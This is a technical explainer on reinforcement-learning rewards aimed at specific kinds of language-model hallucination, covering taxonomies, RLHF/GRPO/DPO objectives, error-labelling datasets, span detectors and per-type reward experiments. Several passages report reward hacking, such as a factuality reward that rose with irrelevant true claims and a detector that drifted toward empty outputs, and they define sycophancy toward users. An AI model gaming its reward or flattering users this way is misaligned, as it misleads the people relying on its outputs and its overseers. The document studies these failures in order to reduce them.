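# Fine-grained rewards against specific kinds of AI hallucination, and their side effects

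## What is a hallucination, and how does reinforcement learning act on it?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Developers first fit that distribution to a huge body of writing, then adjust it in a second phase, post-training, so that the model answers questions instead of just continuing them. Likely text is often true, but not always, and a model can state a wrong date in the same tone as a right one. Researchers call such output a hallucination. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) define it as fluent, grammatical content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence".

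Reinforcement learning is one of the main tools of post-training. The model produces responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score reflects truthfulness, training should make false statements less common. But there are several kinds of false statement, and a score that detects one kind can miss another.

### Kinds of false output

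Suppose a user gives a model a short note on Marie Curie and asks for a biography based on it. The note mentions her birth in Warsaw, her shared 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, and her 1911 prize in chemistry. It also gives her birth year as 1868, a misprint for 1867.

A faithfulness error is a claim that conflicts with, or lacks support in, the document or instructions the model received. A response in which Curie wins the physics prize alone contains this error because it contradicts the note. By the strict standard, a response that adds that she died in 1934 also contains one, even though the date is right, because the note doesn't mention her death. A factuality error is a claim that conflicts with the world or that nobody can verify. A response that invents a childhood friend for Curie and describes her without any sign of doubt contains a confident fabrication.

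The two standards conflict because of the misprint. A response that copies 1868 is faithful to the note but false, and the correct year, 1867, would be unfaithful. A reward that checks claims only against the note reinforces the misprint, while one that checks them against an encyclopedia penalizes it, so the designer has to choose which standard to reward.

An older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, divides hallucinations differently. Alansari and Luqman call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if it adds material that the source neither supports nor refutes, which may be true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also includes the training data in its definition of "extrinsic", and gives the example of an invented "Parisian Tiger" hunted to extinction in 1885. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects to the faithfulness/factuality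 split itself, arguing that it confuses where an error came from with the test that exposes it. The misprinted year is an example, since the error comes from the document but only a check against the world reveals it. The objection seems right for diagnosing a model, but it matters less for rewards, because a reward is only a test and can't detect an error's cause.

The tests also require different evidence. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) relays a proposal to treat factuality and hallucination as separate concepts. Under that proposal, judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas judging hallucination requires only the evidence that the model was supposed to use. The usual sense of "hallucination" is broader and covers both, but the two checks still require different evidence. Checking the Curie biography for faithfulness requires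 one short note, while checking it for factuality requires a search engine or a reference work, and a way to decide which page to trust.

Reasoning errors need a separate check. Suppose the response correctly says that Curie was born in 1867 and won her second Nobel Prize in 1911, and then concludes that she was 54 when she won it. Both dates pass a fact check, but the subtraction is wrong (she was 44). Alansari and Luqman classify this as a faithfulness error called "logical inconsistency", and give the example of a model that calculates 5+5×5 as 50. It is better to treat these errors separately in training, because the mistake is in the inference drawn from the facts.

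Suppose the user asks why Curie turned down the 1911 prize, which she in fact accepted. A response that gives reasons for the refusal adopts the false premise. The model may simply not know that she accepted the prize, or it may be showing sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. One way to tell is to ask the same question without the mistake. If the model then says she accepted the prize, the user's wording changed the answer. Sycophancy also includes more than false statements. For example, lavish praise for a weak essay may contain no claim that anyone could look up.

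A lie differs from an honest mistake in that the speaker believes the statement is false. Whether a model has beliefs in this sense is an open question. The nearest observable equivalent to a lie is when a model gives the right year under ten neutral phrasings of a question, but a wrong year when something in the prompt favours it. A fact-checker given only the final text marks the lie and the mistake identically, so any reward based on that fact-checker does too.

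### From human comparisons to a trained model

The classic way to bring human judgement into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect human comparisons of its responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. Then they adjust the first model, now called the policy, so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

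In the second step a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model has to turn many such choices into a number for any response, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

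A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and equal scores mean 50%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training minimises −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) over all the pairs, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's where the reward model has ranked a pair wrongly or by too small a margin.

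This formula has no term for truth. The reward model can learn to give a biography a lower score for a wrong birth year if raters notice the error and mark it down, but if they miss the error and like the prose, the model learns to give high scores to that kind of prose.

The third step raises the policy's average score, with a brake:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy during training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the policy, compute the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's for each response, and average the results. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Developers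 use this penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, reliable on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy will find odd text that the reward model overrates.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which Lambert derives:

optimal π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β ).

Training reweights the responses the starting model could already produce, making higher-scoring ones more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Two responses with equal scores keep their original odds relative to each other, so in the ideal case training doesn't change the balance between responses that differ only in ways the reward doesn't measure. Real training only approximates this ideal, and it does so by changing parameters that all responses share, so many side effects are possible.

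For tasks with checkable answers, developers can replace the reward model with a program or an answer key. This is verifiable-reward training, the usual way to train models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Lambert notes that many of these training runs also drop the KL penalty, partly because an answer key is harder to exploit than a reward model. But the reward depends only on the end of the response. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *FARCA* that a chain of reasoning full of guesses and invented facts earns the full reward if the last line is correct.

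### Two common algorithms

The objective says what to maximise and leaves open how. The standard algorithm in early RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an extra network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a simple comparison and called the result group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses (64 in the original experiments), each response i receives a reward r_i, and its advantage is

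A_i = ( r_i − mean of r_1 … r_G ) / ( standard deviation of r_1 … r_G ).

Training raises the probability of every token in a response that scores above its group's average (a positive advantage) and lowers it for every token in a response that scores below (a negative advantage). A clipping rule caps how far a single update can go, and the KL penalty is a separate term. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. As Lambert discusses, dividing by the standard deviation turns small differences in reward into large advantages when the rewards in a group are close together.

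Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both the reward model and the sampling. It starts from the same objective and uses the exact solution above to run the argument backwards: if the best policy follows from the reward, then a policy implies a reward, namely β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), up to a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Putting this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a quantity that developers can minimise directly on stored pairs:

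−log σ( β · log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ).

Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler than full reinforcement learning and takes less compute, so many studies of hallucination use it. But the pairs are usually fixed in advance, so the policy gets no feedback on mistakes it starts making during training.

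### One score for many claims

Both algorithms ordinarily work on whole responses. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to improve on this, describes the standard method. The reward model gives the entire text one score, attached to the last token, which does not show which sentences raised or lowered it.

When a reward scores a whole response, it doesn't identify which part is wrong. This is the credit problem. Suppose a Curie biography makes ten claims, nine true and one false, and the reward is the share of true claims, 0.9. If the other three responses in its group score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the group's mean is 0.7 and the biography's advantage is about +1.6, so training reinforces all ten claims, including the false one. If the other three all score 1.0, the biography's advantage is about −1.7, and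 training suppresses all ten claims, including the nine true ones. DPO has the same problem, since it reinforces a false birth year in the chosen response along with everything around it.

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how small the hallucinated part of a response can be. Answers were sampled in groups of eight from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a benchmark of financial questions with supplied evidence. Hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, yet 94.7% of the groups contained at least one hallucinated response. A penalty on the whole response therefore fell overwhelmingly on text that was fine. These figures come from one model on one benchmark, and the proportions may differ for other subjects. Xie and colleagues studied reasoning text, using 100 questions that require combining several facts. True and false facts often appeared in the same response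 or even the same step, and training pushed a substantial portion of them in the wrong direction.

Training on a single score for the whole response can still reduce false claims. Over many samples, the updates to a true claim that appears in both good and bad responses roughly cancel, while a false claim consistently lowers the score of the responses it appears in. But these updates are noisy. Li and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of the whole-response update grows at least in proportion to the length of the response. And if a false claim always appears with the same true one, no amount of sampling will separate their effects on the score.

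*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) argues for a binary reward because it is less noisy than a graded one. The reward is 1 if a check against retrieved documents finds no error in the response and 0 otherwise, and a KL penalty is meant to preserve the correct answers the model already had. The formula for the optimal policy gives this choice some support, since all error-free responses get the same reward and should keep their relative odds. But the reward also favours short responses, even though it doesn't measure length. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, a ten-claim biography will be free of errors about 60% of the time and a three-claim biography about 86% of the time.

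The alternative is a fine-grained reward, split by kind of error, by position in the text, or both. Whether it is worth using depends on three questions. The first is whether it can reduce a specific kind of error. This requires labels that separate faithfulness errors from factuality errors and bad inferences, and training that lowers the kind it targets. The second is whether the reward still works after thousands of updates, during which the policy may find an easier way to score. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage is called reward hacking. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a case in which a reward based on counts of supported claims rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. The third is what else the training changes. The parameters that produce a birth year also affect how long the answer is, how certain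 it sounds, and how readily the model agrees with a user who has the year wrong.

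## How can labels tell one kind of falsehood from another?

A reward aimed at one kind of error needs examples labeled with that kind of error. Developers get these labels in four main ways. People mark the errors in model-written text. A model inserts errors of a chosen type into correct text. A program splits a response into single claims and checks each against retrieved documents. Or developers ask a model the same question many times to test whether it can answer reliably. Some detectors use the network's internal activations instead. All four methods mislabel some examples, and those mistakes carry over into any reward built on the labels.

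### Marking errors by hand

Many detectors learn from one set of hand-made labels for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from passages that a search has fetched. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected 17,790 responses from six models. The models had answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described businesses from records and reviews, and summarised news articles. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields compared each response with its source. They marked every span (stretch of text) that the source contradicted or didn't support, and gave it one of four types:

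- **Evident conflict:** a plain contradiction, such as a wrong number or name.
- **Subtle conflict:** a change of wording that alters the meaning.
- **Evident baseless information:** an invented detail with no support in the source.
- **Subtle baseless information:** an inferred detail, opinion or sentiment that goes beyond the source.

In one example, the source gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, within a wider window of 20 to 32 weeks. A model gave the wider window as the best time, and the annotators labeled this an evident conflict.

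Two people labelled each response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, and a third reviewer looked at cases where they differed considerably. Hallucinations appeared in 43.1% of responses, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on only about 51% of responses. Neither the response-level nor the span-level agreement rate separately measures how often the labellers agreed on the type of hallucination.

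The six models date from 2023, but nothing has clearly replaced the corpus. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public benchmark its authors know of for this kind of task where humans marked spans precisely enough to score single tokens. The paper also uses a second dataset that has only sentence labels from GPT-4o, and it marks every token in a flagged sentence as hallucinated. If a sentence's only error were a wrong year, a reward built on such labels would penalise all the correct words too.

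Researchers who use RAGTruth often discard the types. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, merges all four types into one yes-or-no label per response, and acknowledges that this leaves the type and severity of each span unused. Niu and colleagues found far more baseless information than conflict in the dataset, especially in question answering, so a classifier has fewer examples of conflict to learn from.

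### Inserting errors of a chosen type

Hand labelling is slow and yields few examples of rare errors. An alternative is to insert a known type of error into correct text. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a correct output, the definition of one error type and three examples, and instructed it to introduce that error in a single span and change nothing else. GPT-4o then checked the results against written criteria for that error type, and 82.3% passed, leaving about 90,000 examples.

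Human annotators were much stricter than GPT-4o. Two annotators from the team independently judged each of 1,240 constructed examples for a test set, and only 66.4% met the definition and all the criteria. The annotators agreed 80.6% of the time. They repaired many of the failures for the test set, but no one checked the training examples this way. If the sample is representative, about a third of the training examples have a wrong type, a badly marked span or a second error, but it may not be, because Xu and colleagues sampled equal numbers for each combination of task and type. The automatic filter seems to have helped little, since a model trained on unfiltered examples scored 75.65 at naming types, against 76.29 with filtering.

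*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines insertion with annotation for models that answer questions about images. Gemini-3-Pro inserted errors into responses in which the base model had answered correctly, which produced 12,877 training examples. It also located errors and labeled their types in responses in which the model had answered wrongly, which produced another 14,789. These natural errors matter because inserted ones may be easier to spot or may differ from the errors models actually make.

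Three annotators then checked the labels on 100 test examples and rated 80%, 80% and 76% of them correct. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of the examples. This agreement is weak, because annotators who answered "correct" randomly at those rates would agree on about 66% to 68%. Jin and colleagues report that the annotators usually agreed that a span was wrong but differed over the type of error, for instance whether a wrong number was a misread quantity or a miscalculation.

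### Two ways to divide up errors

That disagreement comes partly from how HalluScope defines its types. It takes 12 types from an earlier benchmark, MHALO, and sorts them by whether perception or reasoning failed. The six perception types are misidentified objects, misread text, and wrong numbers, colours, shapes or positions. The six reasoning types are wrong numerical or spatial comparisons, bad logic, bad arithmetic, misapplied knowledge, and misunderstood questions. But a wrong total looks the same in the output whether the model misread a figure or added incorrectly.

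HAD sorts errors into 11 types, mostly by what the output conflicts with. Two types conflict with the instruction, by doing the wrong task or ignoring a requirement. Three conflict with the input, by contradicting it, adding baseless information or leaving something out. Two conflict with the output itself, through contradiction or incoherent structure. The remaining four conflict with the world: a single wrong fact, a wrong connection between several facts, an invented entity, and an invented claim about a real entity. Sorting errors this way suits rewards better than sorting them by cause, which a reward can't detect. Other schemes have fewer categories. Wu and colleagues' annotators used three, and FG-PRM, which scores steps of mathematical reasoning, uses six.

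Several of HAD's types aren't falsehoods. Doing the wrong task, missing a format requirement, omitting a detail and repeating a phrase together make up 434 of the 1,124 faulty test examples. The type that HAD's main model classifies best, incoherent structure, is one of these. The model's average score is therefore a weaker measure than it seems of how well it tells one kind of false statement from another.

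### Finding an error and naming it

Most of the scores below are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of flagged text that is wrong, and recall is the share of wrong text that the detector flags. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the types, with rare types counting as much as common ones.

| System and test | Finding the error | Naming its type |
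|---|---|---|
| HAD-14B, own test set | 89.1% of verdicts right | macro-F1 76.3 (66.9 from per-type scores) |
| GPT-4o, same test set | 63.1% of verdicts right | macro-F1 41.6 |
| HalluScope-8B, own test set | span F1 72.2 | macro-F1 51.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, same test set | span F1 67.6 | macro-F1 49.1 |
| HalluScope-8B, HalLoc captions | 89.1% of errors found | 71.0% found and named correctly |
| Gemini-3-Pro, HalLoc captions | 69.4% of errors found | 61.3% found and named correctly |

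HalLoc, an independent set of image captions, gives the cleanest comparison between finding errors and naming their type, because both rates are percentages of the same errors. HalluScope-8B found 92.1% of the errors about objects and correctly named the type of 90.7%. For attributes such as colour, it found 86.8% and correctly named 57.8%, so about a third of the errors it found got the wrong type. HalLoc has only three categories, which makes naming easier than on HalluScope's own test.

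Xu and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 76.3 for HAD in their main results, which conflicts with the 66.9 average of their scores for the individual types. By those individual scores, about two thirds of the faulty responses received the right type. The detector scored lowest on two types that are central to factuality, with an F1 of 35.9 for a single wrong fact and 26.9 for a wrong connection between facts. It often labeled both as free of hallucination, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to missing background knowledge.

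A detector's score on inserted errors is also a poor guide to how well it catches natural ones. On FaithBench, a collection of summaries written by real models, HAD-14B reached a balanced accuracy of 51.9%, where guessing gives 50%. FaithBench is hard for GPT-4o too, which reached only 56.3%, but HAD's 89% on its own test set is still weak evidence that it would work well as a reward on a policy's own mistakes.

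Learning to locate errors and learning to name their types seem to help each other. Jin and colleagues trained HalluScope with GRPO, using a reward that gave 70% of the weight to locating spans and 30% to naming their types. Removing the location part lowered macro-F1 for types from 51.7 to 38.2, and removing the type part lowered average span F1 on MHALO from 64.0 to 61.3.

Naming the types seems to help only a little. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues gave a model feedback on its answers over four rounds. Its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 76.8% when the feedback was only a warning that the answer might be wrong, to 77.6% when it marked the wrong spans, and to 79.4% when it also named their types and gave matching instructions. The last gain is about 13 of the 733 questions. However, this experiment corrected the model through prompts, and a reward for each type might help more.

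### Locating the false words

Rewarding part of a response requires a detector that can locate the error, which is harder than deciding whether the response contains one. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth and got an F1 of 78.7 for detecting responses that contain hallucinations, but only 52.7 for locating the hallucinated spans. GPT-4-turbo, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 63.4 and 28.3 respectively.

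Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, used reinforcement learning to train a detector called RL4HS. The detector reasons in writing about whether the source supports the response, then lists the unsupported spans. Its reward is the F1 score for the overlap between the spans it lists and those marked by human annotators. If the response has no unsupported spans and the detector lists none, the reward is 1.

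With ordinary GRPO, the detector drifted towards reporting no hallucination. An empty list earns the full reward on a clean response, but on a faulty one the detector must find the exact hallucinated words to earn it. To counter this, Su and colleagues halved the advantage on clean responses. Halving the reward for a correct empty list wouldn't help. Any other list scores zero on a clean response, so the standard deviation that GRPO divides by would also halve, leaving the advantage unchanged. For the 7-billion-parameter detector, average recall rose from 47.3% to 51.2%, precision fell from 64.9% to 62.9%, and F1 rose from 54.2 to 55.9. Supervised training on the same labels gave an F1 of 50.1.

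Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, tested much smaller detectors on the same corpus. One was a version of LettuceDetect with about 0.4 billion parameters, which classifies each token as supported or hallucinated. The table gives span F1 by task.

| Detector | Summaries | Question answering | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 24.1 | 32.6 | 28.2 |
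| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 38.8 | 58.2 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 36.5 | 44.4 | 45.7 |
| o3, prompted | 48.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| LettuceDetect | 44.6 | 64.4 | – |
| Yamada and Arase's detector | 40.3 | 54.8 | – |
| RL4HS, 7 billion parameters | 50.9 | 56.4 | 60.4 |
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | 57.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 |

Su and colleagues show that, on average, reinforcement learning beats supervised training of the same base models. But they don't compare RL4HS with LettuceDetect, which scores higher on question answering if the two papers ran the test the same way. GPT-5's main error was flagging too much text, with a recall of 71.2% and a precision of 30.0%. The larger RL4HS model has an average recall of 56.1% and precision of 61.3%, so as a reward it would miss about 44% of the hallucinated text, and about 39% of the text it penalised would be sound.

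These detectors also treat all hallucinated spans as one class, but they can be much more sensitive to some types than others, which would make a reward meant to be general selective. Yamada and Arase's detector hides a word of the response, tries to recover it from the source, and labels it as hallucinated if nothing in the source matches well. When one of the authors checked 112 hallucinated words, the detector had missed 12 of the 71 baseless words but 32 of the 41 conflicting ones. A plausible reason is that a contradiction often differs from the source by only one number or name. A policy trained against such a detector would learn to stop inventing details, but the reward would do little to stop it from misreporting the source.

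### Checking claims one at a time

A third method needs no human to mark the text. A program splits the response into atomic claims, each stating one fact. For example, "Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three claims. The program then retrieves documents about each claim and uses a model to check whether they support it. Checking each claim against both the user's document and an encyclopedia separates faithfulness errors from factuality errors, but neither check shows whether an error came from a bad inference.

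Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, used FActScore, a well-known tool, to count the true and false claims in biographies and plot summaries. They took its labels as ground truth, so their results depend on its accuracy.

In HAD, Xu and colleagues added text retrieved from Wikipedia to the detector's input, which helped much more with some kinds of hallucination than others. F1 rose from 81.5 to 98.0 for invented entities and from 26.9 to 52.2 for wrong connections between facts, but only from 35.9 to 37.8 for single wrong facts. They used the entire input and output as one search query, so the search may often have missed the passage needed to expose one wrong detail. Searching for each claim separately addresses that weakness but requires many more searches. Kang and colleagues found FActScore too slow and expensive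 to run during reinforcement learning, so they trained a reward model to imitate its labels.

### Asking the same question many times

None of these methods shows whether the model could have answered correctly, yet the remedy depends on this. A model whose training data lacked the fact should learn to answer "I don't know", while one that usually gets the fact right should learn to give that answer consistently.

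Kang and colleagues estimated how familiar a model was with each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Before fine-tuning, they showed the model a few worked examples, sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones. They treated questions with more wrong answers as less familiar. The estimate is rough. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, 12 samples will include between 4 and 8 correct answers in only about 85% of cases, so a fixed cut-off will misplace many borderline questions. The count also depends on the prompt, which may fail to bring out something the model knows.

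When no answer key exists, developers can compare several responses to the same prompt. SelfCheckGPT does this, assuming that invented details vary between responses while known facts recur. Niu and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth with three extra responses per prompt. It found 71.9% of the responses that contained hallucinations, but only 49.7% of the responses it flagged contained any, for an F1 of 58.8. On HAD's test set, its accuracy was 45.7%, below the 50% that guessing would give. That test suited the method poorly because the extra responses came from a different model from the one that had produced the errors.

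A model can also be consistently wrong. If it has learned a common misconception, it repeats it in every sample, and the sampling method labels the falsehood as knowledge. Sampling is most useful with a fact check, because together they can show when a model gets something wrong that it usually gets right.

### When one error fits two categories

Suppose a source correctly gives Curie's birth year as 1867, but a summary gives 1870. RAGTruth's annotators would call this an evident conflict because it contradicts the source, while a fact-checker with an encyclopedia would call it a factuality error because it is false. If a developer adds a faithfulness reward to a factuality reward, the policy loses twice as much reward for this mistake as for one that only one check can detect. That may be reasonable, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

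HAD avoids the overlap by requiring, for all four factuality types, that the output be consistent with the input. The false year in the summary therefore counts only as a contradiction of the input. Each example also contains only one faulty span. These rules give a classifier distinct categories to learn, but real outputs often contain several errors of different types, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

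RAGTruth uses extra labels to mark some ambiguous cases. Its annotators counted unsupported information as a hallucination even if it might be true, such as the name of a real police officer whom the source article doesn't mention, but they also labelled it "implicit_true". A developer can therefore penalise these spans to enforce strict faithfulness, or exempt them if only truth matters. Another label covers blank database fields. When a restaurant's record had no value for outdoor seating and the model wrote that there was none, the annotators marked the claim as baseless information and noted the blank as the cause.

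### When the labeller hallucinates

A reward model is itself a language model with gaps in its knowledge. When it scores a biography of somebody obscure, it has to guess which claims are true, and its guesses depend on how unfamiliar examples were labeled in training. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers to quiz questions were correct, and varied only the labels on questions the models knew little about. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including wrong ones. When they were all incorrect, it gave low scores to unfamiliar answers, including right ones.

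Scoring too high does more damage than scoring too low. In their experiments with longer texts, a true fact earned +2 and a false one −3. If a claim has probability p of being true, adding it changes the expected reward by

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3,

which is positive only when p is above 0.6. The policy should therefore omit a claim that has a 20% chance of being true, since including it costs 2 points on average. But if the reward model puts the chance at 70%, the claim earns half a point, and training teaches the policy to make it. An error in the other direction teaches the policy to leave out something true, which loses information but adds no falsehood.

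Kang and colleagues compared two reward models for biographies and plot summaries, both built on Llama 2 7B and using labels from FActScore. The standard one was trained on text by GPT-3.5, which contains true facts that are unfamiliar to the smaller Llama model. Such examples teach the reward model that unfamiliar claims tend to be true. The conservative one was trained on text that Llama 2 7B wrote. What Llama 2 7B writes about unfamiliar subjects is mostly wrong, so the unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores.

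Unlike the conservative reward model, the standard one greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects. The policies trained against the two models produced about the same number of true facts, but the one trained against the conservative model produced far fewer false facts at every level of familiarity. It also produced far fewer false facts than the supervised model that training started from, and at least as many true ones.

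This is good evidence that a reward model's own hallucinations can undermine factuality training. It is weaker evidence that making the reward model conservative solves the problem, because the comparison changed two things. The conservative reward model was more pessimistic about unfamiliar claims, but it had also trained on text much closer to what it would later score. The quiz experiments isolated the effect of the labels, but they measured only the reward models' predictions and did not train a policy on those scores.

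## Does a separate reward for each kind of error reduce that kind?

The most direct way to target specific kinds of error is to train a separate reward model for each kind and train the policy on all of them at once. For long answers, this approach dates to Wu and colleagues' 2023 experiments. Earlier researchers had trained separate reward models for different qualities of a response but merged the scores into one number for the whole text.

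### Three rewards for long answers

Wu and colleagues worked with T5-large, a model that was small even then. Its task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, then collected its answers to about 3,350 other questions. Fifteen crowd workers who had passed a qualification test marked three kinds of error in those answers. A separate reward model then learned to detect each kind:

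- **Relevance:** irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text. The reward model gives +1 or −1 after every sub-sentence, meaning a stretch of text that ends at a comma, a semicolon or the end of the sentence.
- **Faithfulness:** facts that the passages contradict or don't mention. The reward model reads the passages too, and gives +1 or −1 after every sentence.
- **Completeness:** information in the passages that the answer should have included. The reward model gives one score at the end, which it learns from pairs of answers as in ordinary RLHF.

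Wu and colleagues call the second of these a factuality reward, but it targets faithfulness errors because it checks sentences against the supplied passages. Only common-sense statements needed no support in the passages.

The workers rarely agreed on where an error began and ended. They agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant and 92% of the time on whether a sentence was unfaithful, so the rewards score these larger units. The workers skipped the faithfulness check for text they had already marked irrelevant, which keeps the two labels from overlapping but leaves false statements in irrelevant text unlabelled.

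The three scores enter training through one formula, which gives the reward for each token t:

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_kj) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ).

Here k runs over the three kinds of error, and j runs over the segments that reward model k scores. T_kj is the position of the last token in segment j. The indicator 1(t = T_kj) equals 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else, so the policy receives each segment's score at the segment's last token. The weight w_k sets how much each kind of error matters. In the main experiment the weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for faithfulness and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the KL penalty, applied token by token, where a_t is the token and s_t is all the text before it. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

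### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a user asks when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize, and the passages cover both of her prizes. Answer A is: "Curie won the physics prize in 1903. She won the chemistry prize in 1910." Answer B is: "Curie won the physics prize in 1903, eight years after her wedding, while teaching at a school in Sèvres. She won the chemistry prize in 1911, five years after her husband's death, and travelled to Stockholm to collect it."

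Answer A has two relevant sub-sentences. One of its sentences is faithful, and the other is unfaithful because the chemistry prize came in 1911. Answer B has two faithful sentences, but four of its six sub-sentences don't address the question. Suppose the completeness model scores A at 0 and B at 0.5. The table adds up the rewards, leaving out the KL penalty, with weights of 0.5 for faithfulness and 0.3 for completeness.

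| Answer | Relevance | Faithfulness | Completeness | Total if relevance has weight 0.2 | Total if relevance has weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B | −2 | +2 | +0.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The correct but padded answer scores higher when the relevance weight is 0.2, but the answer with the wrong year scores higher when it is 0.4, even though faithfulness still has the largest weight. This happens because the relevance model scores answer B six times and the faithfulness model scores it only twice. A reward's influence therefore depends on how finely it divides the text as well as on its assigned weight.

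### What happened to each kind of error

Wu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary RLHF, which used the same workers' preferences between whole answers. They scored both methods on the test set with the three reward models. The share of faithful sentences rose from 74.9% before reinforcement learning to 78.1% with ordinary RLHF and 81.6% with the separate rewards. Ordinary RLHF lowered the share of relevant sub-sentences from 51.3% to 48.2%, while the separate rewards left it at 51.3%.

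These scores come from the same reward models used to train the policy, so they could overstate the gain. But human annotators who checked answers to 200 test questions also found fewer faithfulness errors with the separate rewards than with ordinary RLHF. They judged the separate-reward answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. The gap in overall quality was smaller, with 30.5% judged better and 24.5% worse (61 answers against 49), and could easily be due to chance.

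The comparison doesn't show that splitting the reward by type caused the improvement, because two other things changed. First, the separate rewards score parts of the answer instead of the whole, which can matter a lot by itself. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, where toxicity was the only kind of error, scoring every sentence instead of the whole text lowered the toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081. Second, the ordinary reward model was weak. It picked the answer that the workers preferred only 57.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, while the completeness model chose correctly in 70.9% of its pairs.

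A better way to test whether each reward reduces its own kind of error is to remove one reward and see which errors return. Wu and colleagues did this on their development questions, again measuring errors with the reward models' own scores.

| Rewards used in training | Relevant sub-sentences | Faithful sentences | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
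| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No faithfulness reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Each reward controls its own kind of error. The share of faithful sentences rose in every run that included the faithfulness reward. In the one run without it, the share of unfaithful sentences rose from 26.5% before training to 36.0%, so errors that the reward ignores can become more common. The relevance and completeness rewards pushed the policy towards short, direct answers that made little use of the passages, and many of those answers were wrong. For example, when asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, the policy answered about $2 billion, which the passage gives as the cost of the entire disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

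Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Its answers nearly doubled in length, and three quarters of their sub-sentences were irrelevant. With all three rewards, relevance barely improved over the starting model, so the relevance reward mostly cancelled the padding that the other two encouraged. The conflict also showed during training, when relevance rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose. Only faithfulness rose throughout.

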